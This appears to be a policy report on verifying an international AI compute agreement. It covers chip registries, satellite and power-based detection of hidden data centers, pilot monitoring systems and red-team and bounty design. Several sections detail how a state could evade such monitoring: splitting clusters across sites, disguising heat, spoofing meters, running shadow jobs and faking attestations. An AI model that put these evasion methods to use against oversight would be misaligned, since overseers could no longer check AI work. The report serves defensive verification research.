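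On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of their chips. The company gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch's worldwide total. Only chips from NVIDIA's two newest generations can sign the reports.

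This is useful practice for a treaty, but a treaty couldn't adopt it unchanged. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China would have good reason to refuse software that reports to an American company, and the US would learn nothing from it about Huawei-designed chips. Each side would need landmark servers it trusts, some of them on the other's territory, and software that both have inspected.

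### Satellites, heat and power

If the chip accounts leave a gap, B can search for the building. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which A has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten base most of their assessment on the cooling equipment.

A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat but can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. It normally has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a big cooling plant beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on supermarkets and offices, and one with 100 chips needs little more than ordinary air conditioning.

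The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes largely from an open-source image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do much better. Even if the boundary is right, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, far above the limit in the running case.

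The assessment also assumes that A isn't hiding anything. If A tries to conceal the site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think B can fully rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. An infrared image can show that a supposed warehouse is giving off heat at night, but not what is producing it. To disguise the heat, A could put the chips beside a steelworks or release the heat into a river instead of the air.

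Electricity records offer a partly independent clue. Chips in constant use draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most shops and offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US alone has 137 known mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and B could investigate most of them one by one. It couldn't do that for the 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, whose electricity bills also resemble those of millions of ordinary businesses.

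A also controls these records, unless B steals them, and could keep its power use out of them by generating its own power. But a private gas plant would need fuel and release extra heat, which might make the site easier to see from above, so the two methods are worth combining.

Other sensors help mainly once B has a suspected site. Ground vibrations from cooling equipment might confirm an underground site, but someone has to place the sensors nearby. Intercepting communications is unlikely to reveal a run inside one building, because the heavy traffic between the chips never leaves the building.

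### Many small sites and better algorithms

A could divide 40,000 chips among 50 buildings, with 800 chips in each, so that every building is well below the size recognizable by satellite. It might not need new buildings, since Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 existing data centers with more than 10 megawatts, any of which could house a cluster this small.

Training methods like DiLoCo, described earlier, make the division practical. With the DeepSeek-R1 figures from that discussion, each site would send an average of about 2 gigabits a second, a fiftieth of the capacity of a typical link at the edge of a data center. Bandwidth caps would slow this training down, but they apply only to sites B knows about.

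But dividing the run also creates problems for A. Traffic that would have stayed inside one building now crosses the country, and more people have to know about the project. B is also more likely to find something. Suppose A's territory has 5,000 plausible buildings and B may search 100 of them at random each year. B would have a 2% chance of finding a single hidden site, but about a 64% chance of finding at least one of 50, and that site's connections might lead B to the others. The right to make surprise visits is therefore more useful against a scattered cluster than a concentrated one.

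Better algorithms steadily help A. If, for illustration, they halved the computing needed for a given model every year, a run that takes 40,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years and 800 in about five and a half. The treaty's limit would have to fall to keep up, and 800 chips that B had reasonably ignored at the start would become enough for a serious violation. More efficient chips would also shrink the building and its power bill.

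Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the states succeed in tracking every new chip, B needs to find hidden ones only when the agreement starts, because A can't add to them later. Those hidden chips will also gradually wear out. Early tracking is therefore unusually valuable, since B won't have to look for chips that were registered before negotiations began. It may also be a better use of research money than the search itself, since Koopmanschap and Barten caution that progress on the search may be harder than progress elsewhere.

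### What people know

A secret data center needs electricians and engineers as well as chips, and any of these workers might reveal it. Baker and colleagues devote three of the six layers in their verification system to personnel. Ways to get information from workers include whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence.

The argument for this is that people fail in different ways from machines. A might find a flaw that defeats every network tap, but that wouldn't stop a technician from contacting B. An insider can also report things that no sensor measures, such as what a project is for. A leader who can't be sure everyone will stay silent may decide not to start a secret project.

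Harack and colleagues doubt that such methods would work in closed institutions. Armed forces and intelligence agencies choose staff for loyalty, tell each person little and punish leaks severely. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. His case supports both sides, since one technician revealed a program that Israel had guarded for decades, but everyone who might have followed him saw how he was punished.

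The chance that someone reports a secret project depends as much on how many people work on it as on how willing they are to report it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. With 50 people it is 22%, and if each of those 50 is a tenth as likely to report it, the chance is under 3%. Personnel methods therefore work less well at the same small, closed sites where satellites fail, so B shouldn't treat the two methods as fully independent.

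Financial rewards can help expose violations by companies. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on the bill when that report appeared. A treaty would need another way to fund rewards for exposing a government's secret program, because the government wouldn't fine itself. It would also need to offer informants and their families safety abroad.

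Being interviewed takes less courage. B could privately interview randomly chosen employees of A's AI companies, one at a time, and compare their answers. A could coach them, but it is hard to keep lies consistent across hundreds of conversations. B could also ask where particular researchers have gone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded that the Americans were probably working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing about fission.

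Whistleblowers and interviews seem well worth having for detecting a large project that recruits from private companies. Harack and colleagues' doubts about them seem justified, though, when the project is a few dozen officers with a container of chips.

### Comparing secret power figures

A's electricity records would help B a lot in looking for undeclared data centers, but they would also reveal which military bases are busy and which substations an attacker should hit first. B has its own estimates of how much power various buildings use, but sharing them would reveal what its satellites and informants can see. Both sides want to know whether the records and estimates disagree, without either side showing its numbers to the other.

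A cryptographic tool for this, secure multi-party computation, lets people calculate a result from secret inputs. Suppose A's records list a building at 12 megawatts and B estimates 52. A splits 12 into 700 and −688, keeps the 700 and sends B the −688. B splits 52 into 305 and −253, sends A the 305 and keeps the −253. A subtracts 305 from 700 and gets 395. B subtracts −253 from −688 and gets −435. The two results add up to −40, the difference between the figures, although the piece each side received looks random. If they revealed the −40, each could work out the other's number, so a real system adds steps that reveal only whether the gap exceeds an agreed size.

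The calculation is probably easy, since modern cryptography can readily handle a few thousand buildings. The difficulties lie in its inputs and outputs.

A can enter false numbers and commit to them. It might be deterred because it doesn't know which buildings B has studied. If B has good estimates for one building in 20, and A falsifies the records of 50 hidden sites, the chance that B has studied none of them is only about 8%. Checking that the country's total electricity supply matches its total use would not catch the fraud. The US uses close to 500 gigawatts on average and loses about 5% of its power in transmission, so a 40-megawatt cluster would be too small to detect against that loss.

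B can also cheat, by entering different "estimates" for the same building to narrow down A's true figure. Ten comparisons would be enough to find a number between 0 and 100 megawatts to the nearest tenth. B should therefore have to commit to one estimate per building, and the two sides should limit how often they repeat the exercise.

A mismatch may also just mean that B's estimate was wrong. If 1% of 5,000 honestly reported buildings triggered an alarm, B would have 50 false alarms to inspect. B's choice of sites to visit would also show A where B's intelligence had been looking, unless B mixed in other buildings at random. Nobody appears to have published a working system for comparing grid data between rivals. A first version could compare a cooperative power company's records with an outside team's estimates from satellite images. It would succeed if it flagged nearly all the planted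 false readings, with few enough false alarms for inspectors to handle, and if neither team could reconstruct the other's numbers.

The wider search needs to be tested on data centers that someone has deliberately hidden. An organizer could disguise 30 of them, ten each at about 1, 10 and 40 megawatts, and have several teams search a whole region for them. Using satellite images, equipment sales and whatever power data the agreement might allow, each team would submit a short list of buildings to visit, as B would have to. If the teams reliably found the 10-megawatt sites but not the 1-megawatt ones, negotiators would know that verifying any limit much below 10²⁶ FLOP a year depends on the chip accounts and on people willing to talk.

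## Pilots, adversarial tests and the order of research

Two companies have started to combine these methods into working systems on real AI chips. Amodo is building one in Sheffield that taps network cables and repeats some of the computation, and Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to servers in a European research institute. Most of the public information about these pilots comes from the companies, and both would gain if governments took up verification. Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton, acknowledges this interest in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, saying "talking our own book" describes what the company is doing.

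### What the two pilots contain

Amodo Design's pilot uses one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Taps record the traffic, and Amodo uses DiFR, the scoring method described earlier, to check whether the repeated replies are close enough to the originals. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. It has published measurements for the wipes, but its accounts of the pilot include no results for the complete system. In its next wiping experiments, it will try writing to several disks at once and moving storage out of the trays that hold the chips.

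Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, in a government-funded institute that will keep using them for its normal work. Lucid wants to check where the chips are, what jobs they ran and which model they loaded. A small circuit board starts up before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. The processors attest to the software and model they have loaded, while a programmable network card measures and limits the traffic. Another computer in the cluster compares these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. A hash links each receipt to the previous one, so nobody can later remove one without being noticed.

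Lucid's system commits to measurements of the traffic and keeps no full copy of it. This protects the institute's users, but it means B couldn't pick a reply from June and have it repeated in September, which Cankaya's design would allow. Lucid also intends to build recomputation prototypes. The system's check on which model is running relies on attestation, which the TEE.fail researchers defeated in 2025, so the check's reliability depends largely on whether the power and network readings would expose a false report.

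The most useful part of Lucid's plan may be its rules for the red team. The host institute writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. Before testing starts, the two agree on how to publish the results, including the failures. The attackers will try to replace firmware, fake attestations and power readings, send data out through hidden channels and physically tamper with the machines. The project is due to last 18 months and has no results yet. Amodo wrote in August 2026 that Lucid was already operating the testbed, but Lucid's own undated account describes a project that is just starting.

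These pilots are small. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the running case, so Lucid can test whether its mechanisms work but not whether they work at scale. Lucid says that the system is not treaty-grade and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Other teams are building parts. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop run by two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a recomputation prototype that overcomes differences between honest chips' results. Researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed zero-knowledge proofs of how much computation a training run used. Such proofs would be very useful for a treaty like the one in the running case.

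Fewer people build this equipment full time than attendance at a workshop suggests. tomsmilton estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work on it full time, on fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on technical work for international agreements has been under £15 million. These are one company's estimates, and they support its case for more funding. But even if they are several times too low, the field can't pursue every design at once.

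### How to run a fair attack

A red team's failure to break a system means little unless we know what the team was trying to do and what it was allowed to use. A test should start with a claim as precise as the one in a treaty, such as "From 1 to 30 June, these 16 chips ran only inference, and only on models from the list." The attackers win if they break that rule and the system still reports compliance. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists three broad threats to test against. In the running case, A might make training look like inference (evasion), feed false readings to a meter (spoofing), or run an unlogged job alongside a logged one (shadow execution).

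The attackers should have what A would have. They need control of the servers' software, permission to open the machines, a stated budget and enough time. They also need spare copies of the monitoring equipment, because a government would practice in secret before attacking the real system.

Cankaya, in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, makes this point while arguing that verification is easier than it looks. He borrows the idea of a "covert adversary", one that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. B can deter such an adversary whenever the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If A would lose four times what it hoped to gain, any detection chance above 25% would deter it. A also has to stay hidden for the whole training run. With a 10% chance of detection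 each week, a 20-week run would have an 88% chance of being discovered.

That last figure assumes that the risk in each week is independent of the others. If A has already found a trick that works reliably on a copy, twenty weeks may carry little more risk than one. Cankaya replies that A would still have to get past every layer of defense at once. That is true, but only a test in which the attackers can rehearse will show how hard it is.

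The organizers also need to measure how often the system misses a violation and how often it accuses an honest operator. They could toss a coin each week to decide whether the attackers cheat, without telling the inspectors the result. Over eighteen months, or about 78 weeks, the attackers would cheat in roughly 39 weeks and behave in the other 39. If the inspectors judged every week correctly, we could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 7% of violations of the kinds the attackers tried, though a new method of cheating could escape detection much more often.

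Small pilots can find serious flaws, but they can't show that false alarms are rare enough for a large site. In 39 honest weeks, two servers provide a combined year and a half of operation. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be two a year per server, or 2,500 a year across A's 1,250 servers.

Lucid has published targets for its test, but none for these two rates. It aims to detect traffic above an agreed limit and unauthorized movement of the chips, fix every serious security flaw the testers find, and estimate computation from power readings with an error of at most 10%. That last target is too loose for the running case. Ten percent of the 7.2 million chip-hours in June is 720,000, enough for a training run slightly above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Random errors would mostly cancel out across thousands of chips, but A would try to push the errors all in the same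 direction.

A failed check can be an honest error, so a fair test should also include the investigation after the alarm. The inspectors would have to say whether each failure was an accident or an attack, and the organizers would know the answer. Cankaya warns that detection will not deter the Prover if it can plausibly blame malfunctions, while an agreement that treats every bug as cheating will soon collapse. One reader of his draft worried that the AI systems Cankaya wants to use as inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating Prover could persuade the Verifier to ignore them.

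Finally, another team should play a dishonest B and try to steal secrets through the monitoring equipment. The UK did something similar in 1988 and 1990, according to tomsmilton. It ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without exposing confidential information. A government could run such a test in its own data centers without a rival's agreement.

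### What bug bounties can add

Baker and colleagues mention a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, as one way to test verification proposals. NIST already runs public contests to choose encryption methods. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST had advanced to the fourth round of one such contest only weeks earlier. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. The contest exposed the flaw before governments came to rely on SIKE, but experts had studied the design for years without finding it.

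Bounties work best for parts that many people can examine at home, such as the hashing code in a tap, the software that repeats a job or the program that wipes memory. Few outsiders have a rack of AI chips to practice on. Lucid Computing offers some help. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* invites qualified researchers to use a test site in Sunnyvale, California, for free if they commit to publishing the results. The site currently has one cabinet, and Lucid doesn't guarantee any AI chips.

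The prize also has to compete with other uses of a flaw. An intelligence agency that found a way past B's monitors would keep it secret, and a private researcher might sell it to one. A $3 million prize would far exceed the usual bounties from chip companies but equal only 1% of the value of A's chips. The organizers should pay for all three kinds of failure: hiding a forbidden job, making an honest operator look guilty, and extracting the operator's secrets.

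An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that the system is secure, since the best attackers may not have entered. So a bounty can't replace a red team that has to attack the system and report everything it tried. A bounty seems most useful before the red team starts, as a cheap way to remove the easier flaws.

### Six layers that may not be independent

Verification doesn't need a perfect method if it can combine several imperfect ones. Suppose B has three layers, each of which catches half of all violations. If the layers fail independently, the chance of catching a violation is

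$$1-(1-0.5)^3 = 87.5\%$$

But if the same trick defeats all three layers, and A uses it in half of its violations, the three layers together catch only 50% of violations, no more than one layer would alone.

Red teams can measure whether the layers fail independently by recording which layers each attack gets past. If each of the three layers missed 50 of 100 attacks and their failures were independent, about 12 or 13 attacks would get past all three. If 40 did, the layers would share a weakness, and B would probably gain more from fixing it than from adding a fourth layer.

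False alarms add up too. If each layer wrongly flags an honest A 1% of the time, at least one of the three will do so about 3% of the time. Waiting for two layers to raise an alarm would cut false alarms to 0.03%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a real violation from 87.5% to 50%. It would make more sense for B to investigate quietly after one alarm and accuse A publicly only after finding further evidence.

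Baker and colleagues propose six layers for overseeing large-scale AI work and call them "largely independent". They think a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. The strengths and weaknesses below come from their report, but the last column is invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Assumed chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
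| Security features in AI chips | Closest view of the chip's work | Insecure chips, untrusted suppliers | 30% |
| Network taps | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip | 60% |
| Power meters and other sensors, with some work repeated | Can fit existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted machines | 50% |
| Whistleblower programs | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | 20% |
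| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully | 10% |
| National intelligence | May not need A's cooperation | Others can't easily check the findings | 20% |

If all six layers are independent, B has about a 92% chance of catching A. Now suppose A finds a disguise for its training that defeats all three technical layers whenever it defeats the taps. The combined chance that those three layers catch A then falls from 86% to 60%, and B's overall chance falls to 77%.

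The total chance of detection falls much further if A moves the work to a secret building. The technical layers monitor only the chips B knows about, so they would detect nothing there, and the other three layers together have a 42% chance of detecting the work. If A also chooses a few loyal people and keeps them away from outsiders, the chances for whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence might drop to 5%, 2% and 10%, for a total of 16%. In this example, perfecting all the technical equipment in A's declared data center would not raise that total.

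Some layers also rely on the same facilities. Baker and colleagues say that B needs small trusted clusters, among other things, to analyze data from the taps, and that the sensor layer probably needs separate trusted machines too. If A compromised a cluster that served both, both layers would fail together.

The six layers are probably independent enough to be worth combining at a declared site, but much less independent against a small, hidden project. Finding out which violations get past several layers therefore matters more than raising each layer's detection rate.

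### Where the research agendas agree

Several groups have published lists of research priorities, but they answer somewhat different questions. Scher and Thiergart ask which work must start early, while Baker and colleagues list the unsolved problems in each technical layer.

| Source | Work they put forward | What they doubt or leave aside |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | A neutral data center, with confidential computing and network hardware as parallel sources of evidence | New on-chip features, because they spread slowly; whistleblowers in closed institutions |
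| Baker and colleagues | Taps and sensors, trusted clusters, tests for deceptive code and data, open designs for chip security, ways to match a finished chip to its design | No list of open problems for the three layers that depend on people |
| Scher and Thiergart | Start early on secure processors beside AI chips, mutually trusted data centers, tracking of chips and their supply chain, chips limited to inference, and protection of model weights | Classifying work from power readings alone, which a state could probably fool |
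| Cankaya | Simple taps, and repeated work on machines that each side supplies for itself | Chips that both sides must trust; finding hidden sites, which he calls important but leaves out |

In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), Robert Trager, who co-led the report by Harack and colleagues, gives a broader reason for the work but no ranking. He argues that when researchers discover a safer way to build AI, competing developers may use it to increase performance at the same level of risk, leaving nobody safer. They could keep the extra safety if each could confirm that the others were doing the same. He therefore wants research on checking systems that others control as well as one's own, and suggests that companies renting out compute could act as intermediaries, as banks do in financial regulation.

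All four sources in the table recommend having a place to check secret data without exposing it and gathering evidence from outside the AI chip. The groups behind these sources share members, but the reasoning behind their agreement is sound. The chips already in data centers will be there for years, and checking a secret model or log always requires either a trusted place or a proof that doesn't reveal the contents.

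Scher and Thiergart disagree with Cankaya most about new chips. Scher and Thiergart want early work on secure processors. Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states would both have to trust. He cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the change would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. This is a serious problem for the plan to scan a random sample of chips. Redundant machines partly avoid it, because each state has to trust only its own.

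Cankaya's position makes sense for the next few years. Over a longer period it is risky, because if his design fails and nobody has worked on secure chips, the work of making and distributing them would only begin then. The best compromise is probably a small program on simple security chips, while most engineers work on equipment that needs no mutually trusted chip.

Cankaya and Amodo disagree about how many designs to pursue. Cankaya thinks the lack of a shared vision is holding the field back and wants researchers to make strategic bets. Amodo wants many teams to build their own systems for particular claims, so that governments have a choice. Cankaya is probably right for now, because the field has only about 15 engineers. Different teams could still attack a shared design, and new teams could try alternatives once there are enough people to finish them.

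### Choosing what comes first

Three questions can help decide which research to do first: how many treaty claims it would help verify, how soon it could produce something usable, and whether other work has to wait for it. The entries below use the published estimates given earlier, and judgment where no estimate has been published.

| Work | Claims it helps verify | Time to a first usable version | What waits for it |
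|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and registering chips | Nearly all | Inspectors can start at once; a full registry takes years | Accounting for chip-hours, ruling out large hidden sites |
| Taps at the edge of data centers | Most | Months for a demonstration device | Later checks of the recorded traffic |
| A guarded room or neutral data center | Most | Unclear; perhaps a year for a small trial | Tests of secret models, most recomputation |
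| Exact replay of inference | Most | Pilots under way | Much of the work on replaying training |
| Bandwidth caps and memory wipes | Limits on training | Months for caps; wipes are still slow | Little |
| Power meters | Limits on training | Perhaps a year for trials on a real site | Little |
| Replay of training | Rules on how A trains | Probably several years | Agreements that allow some training |
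| New security features in AI chips | Most | About four to eight years to reach most frontier work | Little, if outside devices succeed |

Registering chips should come first. It helps verify nearly every claim, and each month of delay adds to the number of chips that B will later have to find. Much of the work is administrative, so it need not take engineers away from designing taps.

Those engineers should start with taps at the edge of the data center, because B can develop better ways to analyze recorded traffic later but can't recover traffic that nobody recorded. Taps inside the building would give B more information, but they should come later because Cankaya expects them to need a phased introduction.

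Work on the guarded room should start at the same time as work on the taps, even though it will probably take longer. The room is the part most likely to delay everything else, and researchers can test it with public models before any government offers a secret one. If it fails early, there would also be time to develop zero-knowledge proofs instead.

Replay of inference comes next, and replay of training after that. This order helps because checking which model is running is useful even without a treaty. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that such checks would let customers confirm they are using the model that outsiders tested, and would help a developer detect tampering by its own staff. Companies may therefore pay for some of the early work, though a version built for customers may be too easy for a government to fool.

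Adversarial testing has to run alongside all of this. According to Amodo's progress review, which Lucid quotes, nobody has started red-teaming recomputation, and work on securing the replay servers and checking the installation of taps is not on track. If engineers wait for a complete system before attacking it, they may find a basic flaw in one part only after several others depend on that part. Each part needs its own red team as soon as it runs, and the complete system needs red-teaming too.

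### One year or five

If governments want an agreement within a year, they can't wait for most of this research. They would have to rely on inspections and bandwidth caps, and switch off machines that nobody could monitor. Whistleblower protections and interviews would also become higher priorities, since they need laws and trained staff more than new technology. An 18-month red-team cycle would take too long, so testers would have to attack the equipment while it was in use, and the limits would need margins wide enough to allow for any weaknesses they found.

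*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests three measures that could at least slow training. Each could probably gain a year or more if governments acted early enough. They partly target reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Generating those attempts is inference, so A could do it on chips that are supposed to run only inference and use the results for secret training elsewhere.

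- **Account for more than 95% of the computation.** A would have less than 5% left for generating secret attempts. In the running case, that is up to 360,000 chip-hours a month, enough to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in two months. It would slow A down but not verify the treaty.
- **Wipe memory every few minutes.** This would erase a newly trained version of the model before A could finish loading it onto the chips. Amodo's estimate for one tray without disks is 43 minutes, so wiping would have to become at least ten times faster, and faster still if the chips are to do anything else.
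- **Cut hidden messages in the output to less than 0.01%.** If this means a share of the data in the replies, A's 10,000 chips could leak about 64 kilobits a second. The worst-case estimate given earlier was about 30 times higher.

Exact replay could close much of the gap in the last case, so with a one-year deadline it would take priority over the neutral data center. B would probably have to accept replay in a guarded room inside A's building, with each side supplying its own machines, and go without secret tests of what A's models can do. Work on new chips and on replaying training would not produce anything in time, so if the deadline were firm, the engineers doing it would be more useful installing taps or attacking them.

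With five years, researchers could put more effort into work that takes longer to produce results. They would have time for three 18-month red-team cycles, each at a larger site than the last, and for tests in which the United States and China visit each other's data centers. Replay of training might become reliable enough for an agreement that permits some training under set rules, which governments would probably find easier to accept than a complete halt.

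By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, an agreement planned for the end of 2031 could use new AI chips only if design work started almost immediately and went well. The simple security chip that both sides would make together is a safer investment, because it would be useful even if the AI chips arrived late.

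## What governments and companies can do now

No government has agreed to limit its AI work, so nobody knows how much time the field has or whether anyone will use what it builds. Some preparation is still worth doing because it costs little now and gets harder later. Harack and colleagues recommend five steps that a state can take alone and three that involve other states. The costs and losses in this table are mostly judgments.

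| Step | Main cost | What a state loses by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Time for repeated adversarial tests |
| Support open standards | Engineers' time | The chance to make national record-keeping rules compatible |
| Pay outsiders to find flaws | Prize money, owed only when someone succeeds | The chance to fix designs before anyone installs them |
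| Write secret evaluations | Experts who can keep secrets | Tests that are ready when an agreement starts |
| Keep AI data centers away from weapons sites | Very little for a new site | Easy inspections later |
| Track AI chips | Record-keeping | The history of every chip sold in the meantime |
| Protect scientific exchange | Some risk of leaks | Researchers who know their foreign counterparts |
| Follow the verification debate and decide when to join it | A few officials' time | A say in the methods that others choose |

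### Preparing alone

Verification research is worth funding even if no rival takes part, because a government can learn from it which promises it could check.

Open standards matter now because US regulators may soon require AI companies to keep more records anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under consideration in early December. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. If that regulator asked for job logs in a form that B's inspectors could also use, companies would have to build the logging system only once. If it chose another form, they might have to rebuild the system later, and B might be unable to check the older records.

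A standard should also let engineers replace its cryptography, because a tap or security chip may sit in a data center for ten years. Both sides need an agreed way to update the device. The US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that eight large technology companies joined the government in calling for a rapid move to methods that should resist quantum computers. The signatures on attestation reports are more exposed to quantum attack than the hashes used for commitments.

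Harack and colleagues want states to prepare tests for secret evaluations of training data and records of model use, as well as of finished models. Experts need time to write these tests and would have to keep renewing them as models improve. A state that starts after signing an agreement may have to accept models it can't yet test properly.

Keeping AI data centers away from weapons sites would make later inspections easier, because inspectors could check the chips without seeing the weapons. An inspector learns little by walking past racks of AI chips but may learn a lot by walking past a missile assembly line. If A puts its 10,000 chips on a missile base, it will later have to move the chips, hide the missiles before each visit or refuse inspections. Adding guards and fences at a separate site is probably much cheaper than moving a data center, even though military land already has them.

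Companies can also prepare for verification without committing to an agreement. When they design a data center, they could route every outside cable through one or two rooms with space for taps, which is much easier to arrange before the site opens. They could start recording each job's software versions and batch sizes, because nobody can replay a job exactly without them.

Companies can also let outsiders examine their work from the inside. According to thezvi, OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. B would have little reason to trust auditors whom A's companies chose and paid. But the work would train people to examine a developer from the inside, and an inspectorate could later hire them.

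### Preparing with other states

Other states will eventually have to trust a chip registry, but a government can start one privately. Suppose, for illustration, that factories ship 500,000 AI chips a month and 1% of them go missing. Each month without a registry then adds 5,000 chips that nobody can trace. Those 5,000 chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about 60 times the limit in the running example.

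A can commit to its registry now and reveal it later. Harack and colleagues describe this as a cryptographic escrow, an idea from nuclear arms control. A would hash the entry for each data center, combine the hashes into one, and give B only the combined hash. B would learn neither the locations nor the number of sites. A could open one entry a year at first and gradually move toward opening any entry B chose, so neither side suddenly lost all its secrecy. A's list could be false and B might not find out for years, so B should choose at least some entries at random from the start.

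Harack and colleagues suggest other ways to begin gradually. Each side could exempt a few sites at first and reduce the number over time. Inspectors from a third country could make the early visits, and each side could send its own inspectors later. These arrangements would leave gaps in the early years, but they might persuade armed forces to accept a system they would otherwise block.

Scientific exchange already exists and mainly needs protection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the United States' most frequent foreign partner since 2017. Academics already have to check their partners against sanctions lists and their subjects against export-control lists. A scientist who can't tell whether a tap design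 counts as controlled technology may drop the project. Governments could prevent this by publishing a short list of verification topics that researchers may discuss freely.

### A program for Washington

The Institute for Progress sets out the most detailed program in its full report on the recommendations by Fist and colleagues. The program would create an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. No organization has the job of making sure verification tools are ready when governments need them. AIVEC would decide which claims to work on, set deadlines, give grants to technical teams, and advise diplomats on what they could verify.

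| Proposal | Who would act | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expand CAISI | Congress | At least $84 million a year, for 184 staff |
| Create AIVEC | CAISI and industry | None |
| Build hardware testbeds | AIVEC, with donated equipment | Over $3 million for one rack-scale system, tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
| Run prize competitions | AIVEC and CAISI, with philanthropic money | None, but a similar contest paid out over $4 million |
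| Build a fully verifiable data center | AIVEC, with industry and nonprofits | None |
| Start research programs | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | NSF has $1.5 billion over ten years for a wider initiative that could include this work |
| Find and monitor foreign AI computing | Intelligence agencies | None |
| Keep a registry of AI chip sales | The Commerce Department's export-control bureau | None |
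| Prototype a data center that protects model weights from theft | Department of War, intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers | $37–50 million for a proof of concept, $277–345 million at full scale |

These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. CAISI's proposed budget would buy about 2,800 chips at $30,000 each, just over a quarter of the number A has in one building. CAISI would also spend much of that budget on other AI work, so only part of it would be available for verification.

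People may be scarcer than money. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls that count optimistic. The figure of about 15 given earlier covers only engineers who build the equipment full time. Prizes could attract more people. The contest behind the $4 million figure rewarded faster zero-knowledge cryptography, and average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times. A similar gain would cut FlashProve's overhead from about 72 times a normal run to between 6 and 31 times, though nobody knows whether FlashProve can be improved that much.

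One proposal is a large competition that awards prizes to teams for breaking mock agreements without getting caught, or for proving that another team has broken one. Each team would run real AI work on a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, enough for several hundred chips, under rules such as a ban on training. Some of the suggested rules may be impossible to verify, including one that allows reinforcement learning only if it makes a model safer, and it would be much better to find that out in a competition than after signing a treaty.

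The Institute accepts that no competition could match an attack by a government's best operatives, so it also wants intelligence agencies to attack the verifiable data center. It keeps that building separate from the one that protects model weights, because some monitoring equipment gives thieves extra ways in. This form of the transparency-security tradeoff remains even if A and B trust each other completely.

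American leadership could also make other governments trust the tools less. The Institute accepts this risk because it thinks speed matters more than early international support. That seems reasonable for testbeds, which other countries can copy, but less so for a tap or a security chip that China would have to install in its own buildings. Chinese engineers should therefore have a chance to examine and change those designs before they are final.

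### Research that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines four risks of cooperating with a rival: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. The paper concludes that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols is particularly well suited to cooperation.

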